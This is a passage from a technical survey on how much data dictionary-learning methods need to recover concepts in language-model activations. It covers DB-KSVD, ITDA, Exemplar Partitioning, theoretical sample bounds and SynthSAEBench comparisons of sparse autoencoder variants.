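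*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) deals with the first reason. It computes the dot products between entries once and reuses them, so each step of matching pursuit is mostly a lookup and an addition. It also updates many entries in parallel on different processor threads and uses a new batch of 65,536 activations in each round. On Gemma-2-2B, 40 rounds used 2.6 million activations. With 4,096 entries and 20 of them active per activation, this took about 8 minutes on a machine with 128 threads, compared with an estimated 30 days or more for the original algorithm. With 80 active entries, a round took 338 seconds instead of 5, so 40 rounds would take nearly four hours. These times exclude running the language model.

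The reconstruction error had mostly levelled off after about 1.3 million activations. On six benchmark measures, DB-KSVD almost always beat the ReLU sparse autoencoder, except on AutoInterp, which measures interpretability. It was generally competitive with newer versions of the autoencoder. Valentin and colleagues suggest that such different methods may score alike because both are close to the theoretical limit. The benchmark might also be too coarse to distinguish them. The results don't show how few tokens an autoencoder needs to reach the same scores, and Valentin and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

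Their image experiments show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations better but be worse at detecting image classes. DB-KSVD and the autoencoder each learned 4,096 entries from about 1.3 million ImageNet images, with 32 active per image. On the larger of two DINOv2 models, DB-KSVD explained 81.7% of the variance and the autoencoder 79.4%. But when Valentin and colleagues used one entry to detect each image class, the autoencoder reached 93.2% accuracy and DB-KSVD 89.3%. The gap narrowed when the classifier could use several entries per class. DB-KSVD appears to have spread some classes over more entries, which doesn't harm reconstruction but makes a single entry a worse detector.

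### ITDA: adding the activations that the dictionary can't rebuild

Fel and colleagues kept their entries close to observed activations. In *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) make every entry an observed activation, scaled to length one. ITDA needs no gradient descent and doesn't adjust an entry's direction after adding it.

The method starts from a small dictionary, such as a set of common activations, and goes through the text in batches. It uses matching pursuit to reconstruct each activation x as x̂ from a fixed number of dictionary entries, then computes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². If the error exceeds a threshold τ, it adds the activation to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. Several similar activations in one batch can all have errors above the threshold, so Leask and colleagues remove duplicates afterwards.

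Suppose ITDA starts with an empty dictionary, may use two entries per activation, and has τ = 1.5. It receives (2, 0), (3, 1), (0, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0).

1. With no entries, the error for (2, 0) is 4, so ITDA adds (1, 0).
2. It rebuilds (3, 1) as 3 × (1, 0). The error is 1, so it adds nothing.
3. The entry (1, 0) is no help with (0, 3). The error is 9, and ITDA adds (0, 1).
4. It can now rebuild (2, 2) and (4, 0) exactly, and the dictionary stays at two entries.

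A concept can therefore enter the dictionary the first time it occurs, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs many updates to learn one. But any activation that is hard to rebuild also gets an entry, whether or not it corresponds to a concept. A weak concept that only ever adds (0, 1) to an activation, as in the second step, never gets an entry, however often it occurs, because the error never exceeds 1. The threshold applies to the absolute error, so the activation's length matters too. The activation (6, 2) points in the same direction as (3, 1), but in the second step it would have had an error of 4 and entered the dictionary.

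Leask and colleagues report that ITDA needs about 1% of the data and 1% of the time that sparse autoencoders need. The data figure compares the 1.2 million tokens at which their ITDAs performed best with the hundreds of millions used for the autoencoders. Their times for GPT-2 Small show ITDA to be only 15 to 60 times faster, since an ITDA took 8 minutes on average and an autoencoder took two to eight hours, depending on its width.

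The saving came with worse reconstruction on some models. Leask and colleagues used the same reconstruction score as Dalili and Mahdavi, after cutting the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size for comparison. On two small Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU autoencoders and worse than TopK ones. On Gemma-2-2B, it did substantially worse than the autoencoders. The claim of equal performance from 1% of the data therefore holds for some models and some versions of the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues don't recommend replacing autoencoders that are already available.

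Leask and colleagues see more use for ITDA on models for which nobody has trained an autoencoder. They built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card, using a million activations from each. At the time, the largest model with public sparse autoencoders had 27 billion parameters. However, the evidence that these dictionaries contain concepts consists mainly of three hand-picked entries from the 70-billion-parameter model, which respond to the word "How", to expressions of surprise, and to offers of help with homework. They couldn't run the usual benchmarks because collecting enough activations from such large models was too expensive.

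Every entry comes with the text and token that produced it, which gives it a provisional label. This label can be misleading. For example, the homework entry came from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help, and only the other texts on which it was active showed that it depended on the context rather than the word.

These labels also let researchers compare models whose activations have nothing in common numerically. Leask and colleagues measured the similarity of two dictionaries by dividing the number of text positions they share by the number that appear in either. They used this measure to match layers between copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different starting weights. It picked the right layer 88% of the time, compared with 69% for CKA, a standard similarity measure. Copies of the same GPT-2 architecture shared only 56% to 59% of their entries, so a large part of the dictionary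 depended on the particular model.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning (EP) also fills its dictionary with observed activations, but, like k-means, it assigns each activation to one entry instead of representing it as a sum of entries. Rumbelow chose fixed exemplars over the moving averages that k-means uses because regions built around a moving average often drifted towards the overall mean and ended up containing most of the data.

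The algorithm works as follows.

1. **Calibrate.** EP takes a sample of activations and computes a centre μ. It averages their directions, and places μ along that average direction at the mean length of the activations' projections onto it. It then measures the distances between pairs of activations in the sample, after centring and normalising them as in the next step. The user chooses a percentile p, and the threshold θ is the distance below which p% of the pairs fall, averaged over batches.
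2. **Centre and normalise.** Each activation a becomes (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖. Activations in a language model share a large common offset, and without this step they would all seem to point the same way.
3. **Join or found.** EP measures the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) to the nearest exemplar. If it is at most θ, the activation joins that exemplar's region. If not, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region.
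4. **Stop.** Construction ends after one full batch in which no activation founded a region.

For example, let the centre be (1, 1), the threshold 0.1, and the activations (3, 1), (4, 2), (1, 4), (3, 3) and (5, 1). Subtracting the centre gives the five vectors from the ITDA example.

| After centring | After normalising | Nearest exemplar | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | none | none | Founds region 1 |
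| (3, 1) | (0.95, 0.32) | region 1 | 0.05 | Joins region 1 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 1) | region 1 | 1 | Founds region 2 |
| (2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71) | regions 1 and 2 | 0.29 | Founds region 3 |
| (4, 0) | (1, 0) | region 1 | 0 | Joins region 1 |

ITDA stored two entries and rebuilt (2, 2) as their sum. EP gives (2, 2) its own region, without any record in the dictionary that it combines the other two. EP also treats (2, 0) and (4, 0) as identical because normalising removes the difference in their lengths.

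The order of the activations also matters. With a threshold of 0.3, EP would return one region if (2, 2) came first, because (2, 2) is close enough to both axes to absorb all the other activations. It would return two if (2, 0) and (0, 3) came first.

EP also stores the average direction of each region's members, which a user can compare with new activations in place of the exemplar. For region 1, the average direction is (0.99, 0.11). Each region also has a coherence, which is the length of the sum of its members divided by the number of members. Region 1 has a coherence of 0.99, and it would be 1 if all three members pointed the same way.

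The percentile determines the size of the dictionary and the amount of data EP needs. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, on text from a public collection called the Pile, p = 10 gave 203 regions after 344,064 tokens, and p = 1 gave 20,295 regions after 15.1 million. That is about 700 to 1,700 tokens per region, whereas Gemma Scope used 244,000 per latent at its narrowest width. EP needs so few because one activation is enough to start a region. The same percentile doesn't give the same level of detail everywhere. At layer 20 of the chat version of the model, p = 1 gave only 5,796 regions.

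Assigning each activation to one region loses much of its content. Rumbelow rebuilt activations from the average direction of the nearest of the 203 regions, with the best length for each, which explained 53% of the variance. EP doesn't aim at reconstruction, and its detection scores on named concepts are much better than one might expect from this figure.

### What saturation shows

Rumbelow calls a dictionary saturated when it meets the stopping rule, and proposes using the dictionary's size as a statistic about the text. To compare kinds of text, Rumbelow calibrated the threshold on the Pile at p = 8. Rumbelow then built separate dictionaries from mathematics problems, programming tasks and chat conversations at each of three layers of Gemma-2-2B, and all nine saturated.

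| Text | Layer 4 | Layer 12 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 regions after 46,573 activations | 62 after 75,530 | 54 after 52,800 |
| Code | 44 after 13,755 | 42 after 40,586 | 42 after 40,586 |
| Chat | 58 after 26,897 | 73 after 46,804 | 89 after 80,144 |

Chat needed more regions in later layers, while code needed about the same number throughout. These differences may reflect how finely the model distinguishes each kind of text, but the stopping rule makes small differences hard to interpret. A batch from a dataset of short texts contains fewer activations, so it's more likely to produce no new region by chance. Another reason for caution is that chat and mathematics had not saturated in an earlier run at layer 12 when it reached its limit of 200,000 activations, even though it used the coarser setting p = 10, which should saturate sooner. The runs may have differed in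 other ways, and Rumbelow did not measure how the counts change if EP stops only after several empty batches.

Saturation doesn't show that a dictionary covers rare concepts. A full batch from the Pile has 128 passages of 128 tokens. If a concept occurs in one passage in 10,000, about 98.7% of batches don't contain it, so a batch that creates no new region is almost no evidence that EP has already encountered the concept. More generally, if a fraction q of passages would still create a new region, the chance that none of 128 passages does so is (1 − q)^128, which is still 5% when q is 2.3%, or about one passage in 43. EP also checks after every batch and stops at the first one that creates no new region, so a long build gives it many chances to stop too early.

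The amount of data processed before a dictionary saturates depends mostly on the threshold. At layer 20 of the chat model, EP stopped after 18 batches at p = 8 and after 221 at p = 1. Both dictionaries count as saturated, but the chance that the data contained no example of a concept occurring in one passage in 10,000 was 79% for the first and 6% for the second. For the code dictionary at layer 4, EP stopped after fewer activations than one full batch from the Pile contains.

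Saturation also depends on the text. At layer 12 with p = 8, the Pile gave 325 regions and code gave 42. Part of the difference comes from the smaller batches, but a dictionary built only from programming tasks presumably lacks regions for most other kinds of text. More batches of programming tasks would not reveal this gap, even if none of them added a region.

Even a concept that appears often in EP's data may not get its own region. Rumbelow tested this with 200 short prompts, each made up of a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and took the activation at the last token. The final colour was always red or blue, and yellow appeared only in brackets, in half of the prompts. With a coarse threshold, EP returned two regions, one for each final colour. With a finer threshold, it returned four, one for each combination of colours. Yellow split the red and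 blue regions but never got its own, because the final colour always influenced the activation more strongly.

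## What theory says about the number of samples

A method can't find a concept that never occurs in its data, so the frequency of a concept sets a minimum on the number of tokens needed. This minimum is easy to calculate. Proving that a given number of tokens is enough is much harder, because every such proof makes assumptions that may not hold for language models.

### Seeing a concept at least once

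If a concept is present on a fraction p of tokens, a sample of n independently drawn tokens contains no examples of it with probability (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np) when p is small. For a concept present on one token in ten million, a sample of 5 million tokens has a 61% chance of containing no examples. A sample of 500 million contains 50 on average and almost never contains none.

For a 95% chance of at least one case, exp(−np) must be 0.05. This gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so n must be about 3/p, which is 30 million tokens for this concept. If n independent tokens contain no case, 3/n is a reasonable upper limit on the concept's rate, because a concept with a higher rate would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing. After 5 million tokens without a case, the concept could still be present on one token in 1.7 million.

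The same calculation gives the number of tokens for more demanding aims.

| Aim, with 95% probability | np | Tokens if p is one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| One case | 3.0 | 30 million |
| One case of each of 500 equally rare concepts | 9.2 | 92 million |
| 10 cases | 15.7 | 157 million |
| 100 cases | 117 | 1.17 billion |

One case can be enough for ITDA or EP, but not for a sparse autoencoder.

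Tokens in real text are not independent, so more of them are needed. Suppose the concept is still present on one token in ten million, but always in runs of 20 tokens. A run then starts only once in 200 million tokens. A sample of 500 million tokens has an 8% chance of containing no run, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires 600 million tokens instead of 30 million. Applying the rule to passages is therefore safer. Five million tokens make about 39,000 passages of 128 tokens, and if none of them contains the concept, it could still occur in one passage in 13,000.

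### When the data determine the dictionary

Even if a concept occurs often, the data may not determine its direction. A dictionary is identifiable if every other dictionary that explains the data equally sparsely differs from it only in the order, sign and length of its entries. The sign is arbitrary when codes can be negative, because flipping the signs of both an entry and its code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Sparse autoencoders whose latents can't be negative avoid this ambiguity.

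Suppose there are three concepts in three dimensions, and every activation contains exactly two of them, with randomly varying strengths. Each activation then lies in one of three planes through the origin, and each concept's direction is the line where two of these planes meet. Any two activations lie in some plane through the origin, so two are not enough to identify one of the three planes. If a third activation lies in the same plane, all three almost certainly contain the same two concepts. Nine activations, three from each plane, are therefore enough to determine all three directions.

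Hillar and Sommer (2015) generalise this argument in *When Can Dictionary Learning Uniquely Recover Sparse Data from Subsamples?*. If at most k dictionary entries (atoms) are active at once, and no activation has two different codes of that sparsity, then k + 1 random activations for every set of k atoms determine the dictionary. With 16,384 atoms and 20 active at a time, there are about 8 × 10^65 such sets, so no text dataset could be large enough to meet this condition.

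Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a broader uniqueness result that also covers dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that each activation is an exact, non-negative sum of at most K atoms, that no 2K atoms are close to linearly dependent, and that the inputs include every combination of K atoms in sufficiently varied strengths. Under these conditions, no other dictionary that satisfies the same condition on dependence can describe every activation with fewer active entries, and a smaller one would sometimes need at least twice as many. The result concerns all possible inputs, so it doesn't give a number of samples. Its requirement that the inputs include every combination is as unrealistic for text as Hillar and Sommer's.

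Related concepts are a more ordinary obstacle. Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" has (0.6, 0.8), and every text about a dog is also about an animal. With both at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). A dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same activation with strengths 1.6 and 0.8. It also fits texts about other animals, which use only the first entry. Collecting more text doesn't help determine whether the direction for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8) or (0, 1), because "dog" never occurs without "animal".

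This ambiguity does not affect detection. In both dictionaries, the first entry is active on every text about an animal and the second only on texts about dogs. Peng and colleagues prove that, for such hierarchies, a large enough dictionary identifies when the common concepts are active. They do not claim that it recovers the concepts' directions.

### Classical sample bounds

Other results avoid the astronomical sample count by assuming that the active atoms and their strengths are random. Below, d is the number of dimensions, m is the number of atoms, and k is the number of atoms active at once.

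Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, studied dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. They proved that on the order of d log d samples are enough to determine the dictionary, and gave an efficient algorithm that finds it when k is at most about √d. Their setting rules out superposition because m can't exceed d.

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) allows more atoms than dimensions, as long as the atoms are nearly at right angles and k is again below about √d. Its algorithm compares activations in pairs and groups those that appear to share an atom. The sample requirement includes a term of order (m/k)², which is roughly how many activations it takes for a given pair of atoms to occur together once.

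In *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization*, Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues (2016) analysed a method that, like K-SVD, alternates between estimating codes and updating atoms. It converges to the true dictionary if it starts within a distance of order 1/k² of it. A clustering step must first supply that starting point, whereas sparse autoencoders usually start from random weights.

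In *Sparse and Spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2015) allow for noise and outliers. They prove that the training loss has a local minimum near the true dictionary, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

The table applies these results to Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, using 16,384 atoms with 20 active at once. It leaves out constants and, except in the first row, logarithmic factors.

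| Result | Samples, up to constants | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman, Wang and Wright | d log d | 18,000, but for only 2,304 atoms |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | (m/k)², plus other terms | at least 670,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | m² | 270 million |
| Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach | dm³ | 10 quadrillion |
| Hillar and Sommer | k + 1 for each set of k atoms | 2 × 10^67 |

These numbers differ so much because the results guarantee different things under different assumptions. All are sufficient conditions, so a method might need far fewer samples. None of them transfers easily to sparse autoencoders. The limit of about √d active atoms is 28 for GPT-2 Small, but Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionaries for that model had 120 active values per token. The concepts in a text are also far from a random selection, since a text about courts is likely to mention judges.

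### Recovery and failure in sparse autoencoders

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no biases or sparsity penalty. They assume that overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, like the three directions 120° apart in the earlier example. The true directions are then among those that minimise the loss, but the latents still give the wrong feature strengths.

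For example, suppose the three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder subtracts half the sum of the other two strengths from each one, which gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and ReLU turns the −0.3 into 0. The result is 0 for two features that are present and less than half the true strength for the other. Training on more text wouldn't help, because the autoencoder makes these errors even at the lowest possible loss.

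When features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the interference disappears. Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder then recovers every strength exactly. If it has as many latents as there are features, the solution is also unique apart from the order of the latents. They prove uniqueness only in this limit, so at ordinary sparsity other dictionaries might reach the same loss. Unlike this model, ordinary autoencoders have biases and often separate encoder weights, so the failure may be less severe in practice.

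Even if the right dictionary provably minimises the loss, training may not find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a training algorithm that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often the latent is active. The paper proves that a simplified version of the algorithm recovers all the features when each activation is a sparse, non-negative sum of feature directions and further conditions hold. Its experiments, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, used a variant that sorts latents into groups. The proof shows that gradient training can recover a dictionary in principle, but not that the standard versions of the autoencoder do so.

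Theory also offers a reason why more text may not help if the dictionary is too small. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg consider a dictionary with fewer entries than there are atoms, trained on unlimited data to within a constant factor of the lowest loss. Let p_i be the fraction of inputs with atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms beyond the m most common. They prove that a dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

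p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. Their proof assumes that any atom sometimes occurs without any given other one, which rules out hierarchies such as "dog" and "animal". They treat those in a separate theorem.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i². The sum T(m) is then proportional to about 1/m, so the theorem guarantees a number of atoms proportional to √m, and doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. If C were 1, a dictionary of 16,384 entries would be guaranteed to recover only the 128 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number in simulations, so the guarantee is too weak to predict a dictionary's contents. The theorem is still a reason to expect a dictionary to recover common atoms first, and rare ones only when the dictionary is large enough and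 the data contain them.

### Whether a subsample gives the same dictionary

If training on a random tenth of the activations led to the same dictionary as training on all of them, researchers could save most of the cost. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes a theorem on when this is so. It compares an autoencoder trained on N activations with one trained on a random fraction q of them. As N grows with q fixed, the encoder and decoder directions of the two autoencoders converge, apart from the order of the latents, under four conditions:

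1. Both runs have the same architecture, preprocessing, loss and sparsity rule, and give the same weight to each kind of activation.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the average loss over all possible activations, for every setting of the weights at once.
3. Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest loss on its sample as the sample grows.
4. All the settings that minimise the loss over all possible activations have the same directions, and any clearly different set of directions has a clearly higher loss.

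In the proof, let a be the largest gap, over all settings of the weights, between the loss on the sample and the loss over all activations. Let η be the amount by which training falls short of the lowest loss on the sample. The trained autoencoder's loss over all activations then exceeds the minimum by at most 2a + η. By the fourth condition, any dictionary more than a distance ε from the optimal one has a loss at least Δ above the minimum. So if 2a + η is smaller than Δ, the trained dictionary is within ε of the optimal one. The same holds for the other run, so the two dictionaries differ by at most 2ε.

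The theorem gives no number of samples, because a, η and Δ are all unknown. With q fixed, the smaller sample also grows without limit, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether 5 million tokens are an adequate substitute for 500 million. It does suggest why rare concepts need more samples. If only one concept's direction is wrong, the loss rises in proportion to how often the concept occurs, so Δ is proportional to p. The gap a usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. By this argument, getting a below Δ for a concept ten times as rare would take a hundred times as many samples. A sharper proof might reduce that increase, but not below the tenfold increase needed just to see the concept.

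The first condition is the easiest to satisfy, since researchers can keep the settings fixed and choose activations at random. It fails if they select the most varied activations or switch to another kind of text. The second is also plausible for large samples.

The third and fourth conditions are more doubtful. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders on the same data to minimise the same loss, yet the two shared only 42% of their latents. A shortage of data can't by itself explain this disagreement. Either training failed to reach the minimum, or very different dictionaries had almost the same loss. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents still span much the same subspace, which suggests that the second explanation holds for at least part of the dictionary.

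Concepts with more than one dimension can violate the fourth condition. Suppose a concept's activations are spread evenly around a circle, and 32 latents divide the circle between them. Rotating all 32 by the same small angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good. More data would make the estimate of the loss more precise but would not help choose among them.

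The fourth condition may still hold for part of a dictionary. On two text-embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary. Stable common features could therefore coexist with unstable ones, but the theorem treats the dictionary as a whole and gives no separate guarantee for the stable part.

### Sample bounds for single directions and subspaces

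Dalili and Mahdavi compare the cost of splitting a concept among many atoms with the cost of learning its subspace. Suppose a dictionary has N fixed atoms and assigns each activation to the atom whose line is closest. They prove that, for every atom to receive at least one activation with probability 1 − δ, the number of samples must satisfy

n ≥ (N − 1) ln(N(1 − δ)/δ)

With 16,384 atoms and 95% confidence, this is about 207,000 samples. If the atoms are equally common, the 3/p rule gives 49,000 samples to see a given atom, and the rest are needed to see all of them. The total is lowest when frequencies are equal. If one atom receives only one activation in ten million, seeing it takes about 30 million samples. Published training budgets far exceed 207,000 tokens, so this bound is no obstacle in practice. The bound also assumes that the dictionary has already been learned, and learning an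 atom takes much more than seeing it once.

Their second bound concerns a concept that occupies a subspace with d_i dimensions. They estimate the subspace from the directions in which samples of the concept vary most. With probability at least 1 − δ, every activation of the concept lies within ε of the estimated subspace if

n ≥ 128 d_i² ln(2d/δ) (t/ε)²

where d is the number of dimensions in the whole activation and t is the length of the concept's part of it. For a two-dimensional concept in Mistral-7B, with d = 4,096, an error of 10% and 95% confidence, this gives about 615,000 samples. These must all be samples of that one concept. If it is present on one token in a thousand, collecting them takes 615 million tokens.

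The two formulas are comparable only when all the atoms share one concept, and a two-dimensional concept doesn't need 16,384 atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi's rule lets an atom represent both directions along its line, so 16 atoms can cover a circle to within 10%, half the number an ordinary autoencoder needs. For more dimensions, dividing the area of the sphere by the area one atom covers gives a minimum number of atoms. The next table uses this minimum in the first formula, with the same error, confidence and d.

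| Dimensions of the concept | Atoms needed, at least | Necessary to see every atom | Sufficient for the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 86 | 615,000 |
| 4 | 2,350 | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| 6 | 293,000 | 4.6 million | 5.5 million |
| 7 | 3.2 million | 57 million | 7.5 million |

By these formulas, subspaces have the advantage only for concepts with seven or more dimensions. Reducing the error ε would help subspaces in high dimensions, because the number of atoms grows as (t/ε)^(d_i − 1) and the subspace formula only as (t/ε)². It would hurt them for a two-dimensional concept, where halving the error doubles the number of atoms but quadruples the value of the subspace formula.

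However, the table compares a necessary number of samples for splitting with a sufficient number for learning the subspace, so it can't show that splitting needs fewer samples in low dimensions. Splitting may need many more than 86 samples, and learning the subspace may need far fewer than 615,000. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof assumes samples without noise or other concepts. Under that assumption, d_i random samples determine a subspace of d_i dimensions; for example, two samples in different directions determine a plane. In this setting, learning the subspace therefore always takes fewer samples than seeing every atom.

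Real activations contain noise and many other concepts, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which tokens contain the concept. Neither formula covers this case. Dalili and Mahdavi present the comparison as a potential drawback of splitting and leave noisy mixtures of concepts to future work.

### Representations for known concepts

For some purposes, a representation only has to preserve the answers to questions that someone has already chosen. Hu, Jayant and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features*, study an encoder that compresses each input before anyone picks a yes-or-no question from a known family. Afterwards, a decoder must be able to answer any question in the family, with an error on at most a fraction ε of inputs. They prove that the encoder can learn such a representation, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of unlabelled samples of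 order

(v log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here v is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs for which the questions can produce every possible pattern of answers. A family of 500 concepts has a VC dimension of at most 8, because nine inputs have 512 possible patterns. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 5,700 samples, apart from an unknown constant. Hu and colleagues also have a method that produces shorter representations, but the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with another measure of the family's complexity.

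This small number is possible because the encoder already has a rule for answering each question. The result therefore doesn't apply to discovery, or to a concept that a researcher can define only through labelled examples. It is also of little use for rare concepts unless ε is well below p, the fraction of inputs that contain the concept, because a decoder that always answers "no" is wrong only on that fraction. For a concept present in one input in ten million, setting ε to a tenth of that rate means the formula requires more than 20 billion samples.

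## Tests on synthetic data with known features

Synthetic data lets researchers check a dictionary against the true features, which they can't do with a language model's activations because nobody has a complete list of the features in them. The experimenter chooses the feature directions, decides which features each sample contains, and adds up those features' directions to make an activation. The experimenter then runs the dictionary method on the activations alone and compares the learned dictionary entries with the true directions.

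Many earlier tests on synthetic data used fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. One graphics card generates about 300,000 synthetic activations per second, or 200 million in about 11 minutes, without running a language model.

### How SynthSAEBench generates activations

The generator makes each activation in four steps.

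1. It draws a normally distributed random number for each feature. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
2. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's frequency. For a feature with a frequency of 2.3%, the threshold is 2.
3. Some features have a parent, as "dog" has "animal". The generator removes any feature whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, it keeps one at random, so "dog" and "bird" never occur together.
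4. It gives each remaining feature a strength, which for a child depends partly on the parent's strength. It then multiplies the directions by the strengths and adds them up, along with a fixed offset.

The hierarchy has 128 trees of 85 features each, which together contain about two thirds of all the features. Frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples for the most common feature down to 0.05% for the rarest, and the average sample contains 34 features. The directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

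Some of these settings are mild compared with real text. Apart from the hierarchy, the correlation between two features' random numbers is typically only about 0.05, much weaker than one would expect between the concepts of courts and judges. Even the rarest features occur in one sample in 2,000, or about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. A concept present on one token in ten million would need a trillion tokens to occur that often.

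### Scoring directions and detection

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well a dictionary's directions match the true features. An algorithm pairs entries with features, one to one, to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity, and the MCC is the average over the pairs. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a method returns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.6, so the MCC is 0.8. If both entries could match the first feature, the average would be 0.9, even though neither is close to the second. Random directions would also score above zero, since each has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of the 16,384 features.

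F1 measures detection. It combines precision P, the share of flagged samples that contain the feature, with recall R, the share of samples containing the feature that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 0.72 when precision is 0.9 and recall is 0.6. Unlike AUROC, F1 heavily penalises false alarms on rare features. The detector in the earlier example caught 90% of the positives and wrongly flagged 5% of the negatives. If the concept occurs in one text in a thousand, its F1 is about 0.03.

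### Results with too few latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five versions of sparse autoencoder on 200 million samples each. They gave each dictionary only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features in the data, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best version, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear classifiers for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect features better than the autoencoders did.

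The classifiers used far fewer samples, but they were labeled. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 2 million activations, knowing which features were present in each, and trained the classifiers on 80% of them. Nobody has that many labels for a real concept, so 0.974 is better read as an upper reference point than as evidence that classifiers need less data.

The matching pursuit version reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1, while Matryoshka did the opposite. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which made the features overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. This is a problem for anyone who decides how much text to use by waiting for the reconstruction error to level off, as Gao and colleagues did.

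Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the linear representation hypothesis can't explain these failures, because it holds exactly in their data, and they blame the autoencoders and their training instead. The small dictionary is also part of the explanation, since 16,384 features can't each have their own latent when there are only 4,096, and mixing several features in one latent can reduce the reconstruction error.

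### Results with one latent per feature

In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by training dictionaries with 16,384 latents. They also introduced BeFOND, a method that differs from an ordinary autoencoder in two ways.

BeFOND has no encoder. It starts by giving each latent a low probability of being active. It then repeatedly raises the probability for latents whose directions fit the activation, and lowers it for latents whose directions overlap with others that already explain the activation. Matching pursuit also accounts for what other latents explain, but unlike BeFOND, it can't revise its early choices.

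BeFOND also differs in how it learns rare features. In ordinary gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction is proportional to how often the latent is active. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, so the slowest part of the dictionary would take at least 800 times as long as the fastest to correct the same share of its error. Most autoencoders use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, Adam still leaves a gap of at least √800, or about 28 times. BeFOND rescales the updates to cancel the effect of frequency. They prove that all directions are then learned equally fast, provided that the latents' estimated activity is held fixed during each update and matches the model's prior expectation. A rare feature still has to occur in the data, but BeFOND makes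 more use of each occurrence.

Each method in the table was trained on about 200 million samples. Scores are averages over three random seeds, except those for the modified versions, which used one seed. F1 is averaged over the true features, so a feature that no latent detects lowers the score. A latent counts as dead if it was inactive on a million test samples.

| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
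|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| ReLU | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |

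The modified versions show that a shortage of data was not the main reason for the low scores. For JumpReLU, Vafaii and colleagues periodically restarted inactive latents in directions that the dictionary reconstructed badly, lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, and changed the target sparsity. These changes raised the F1 on rare features from 0.19 to 0.73 with the same number of samples.

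The ranking also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 4,096 latents, matching pursuit did worse than Matryoshka, but with 16,384 it did much better than the unmodified version. Almost none of matching pursuit's latents died, while nearly a third of Matryoshka's did.

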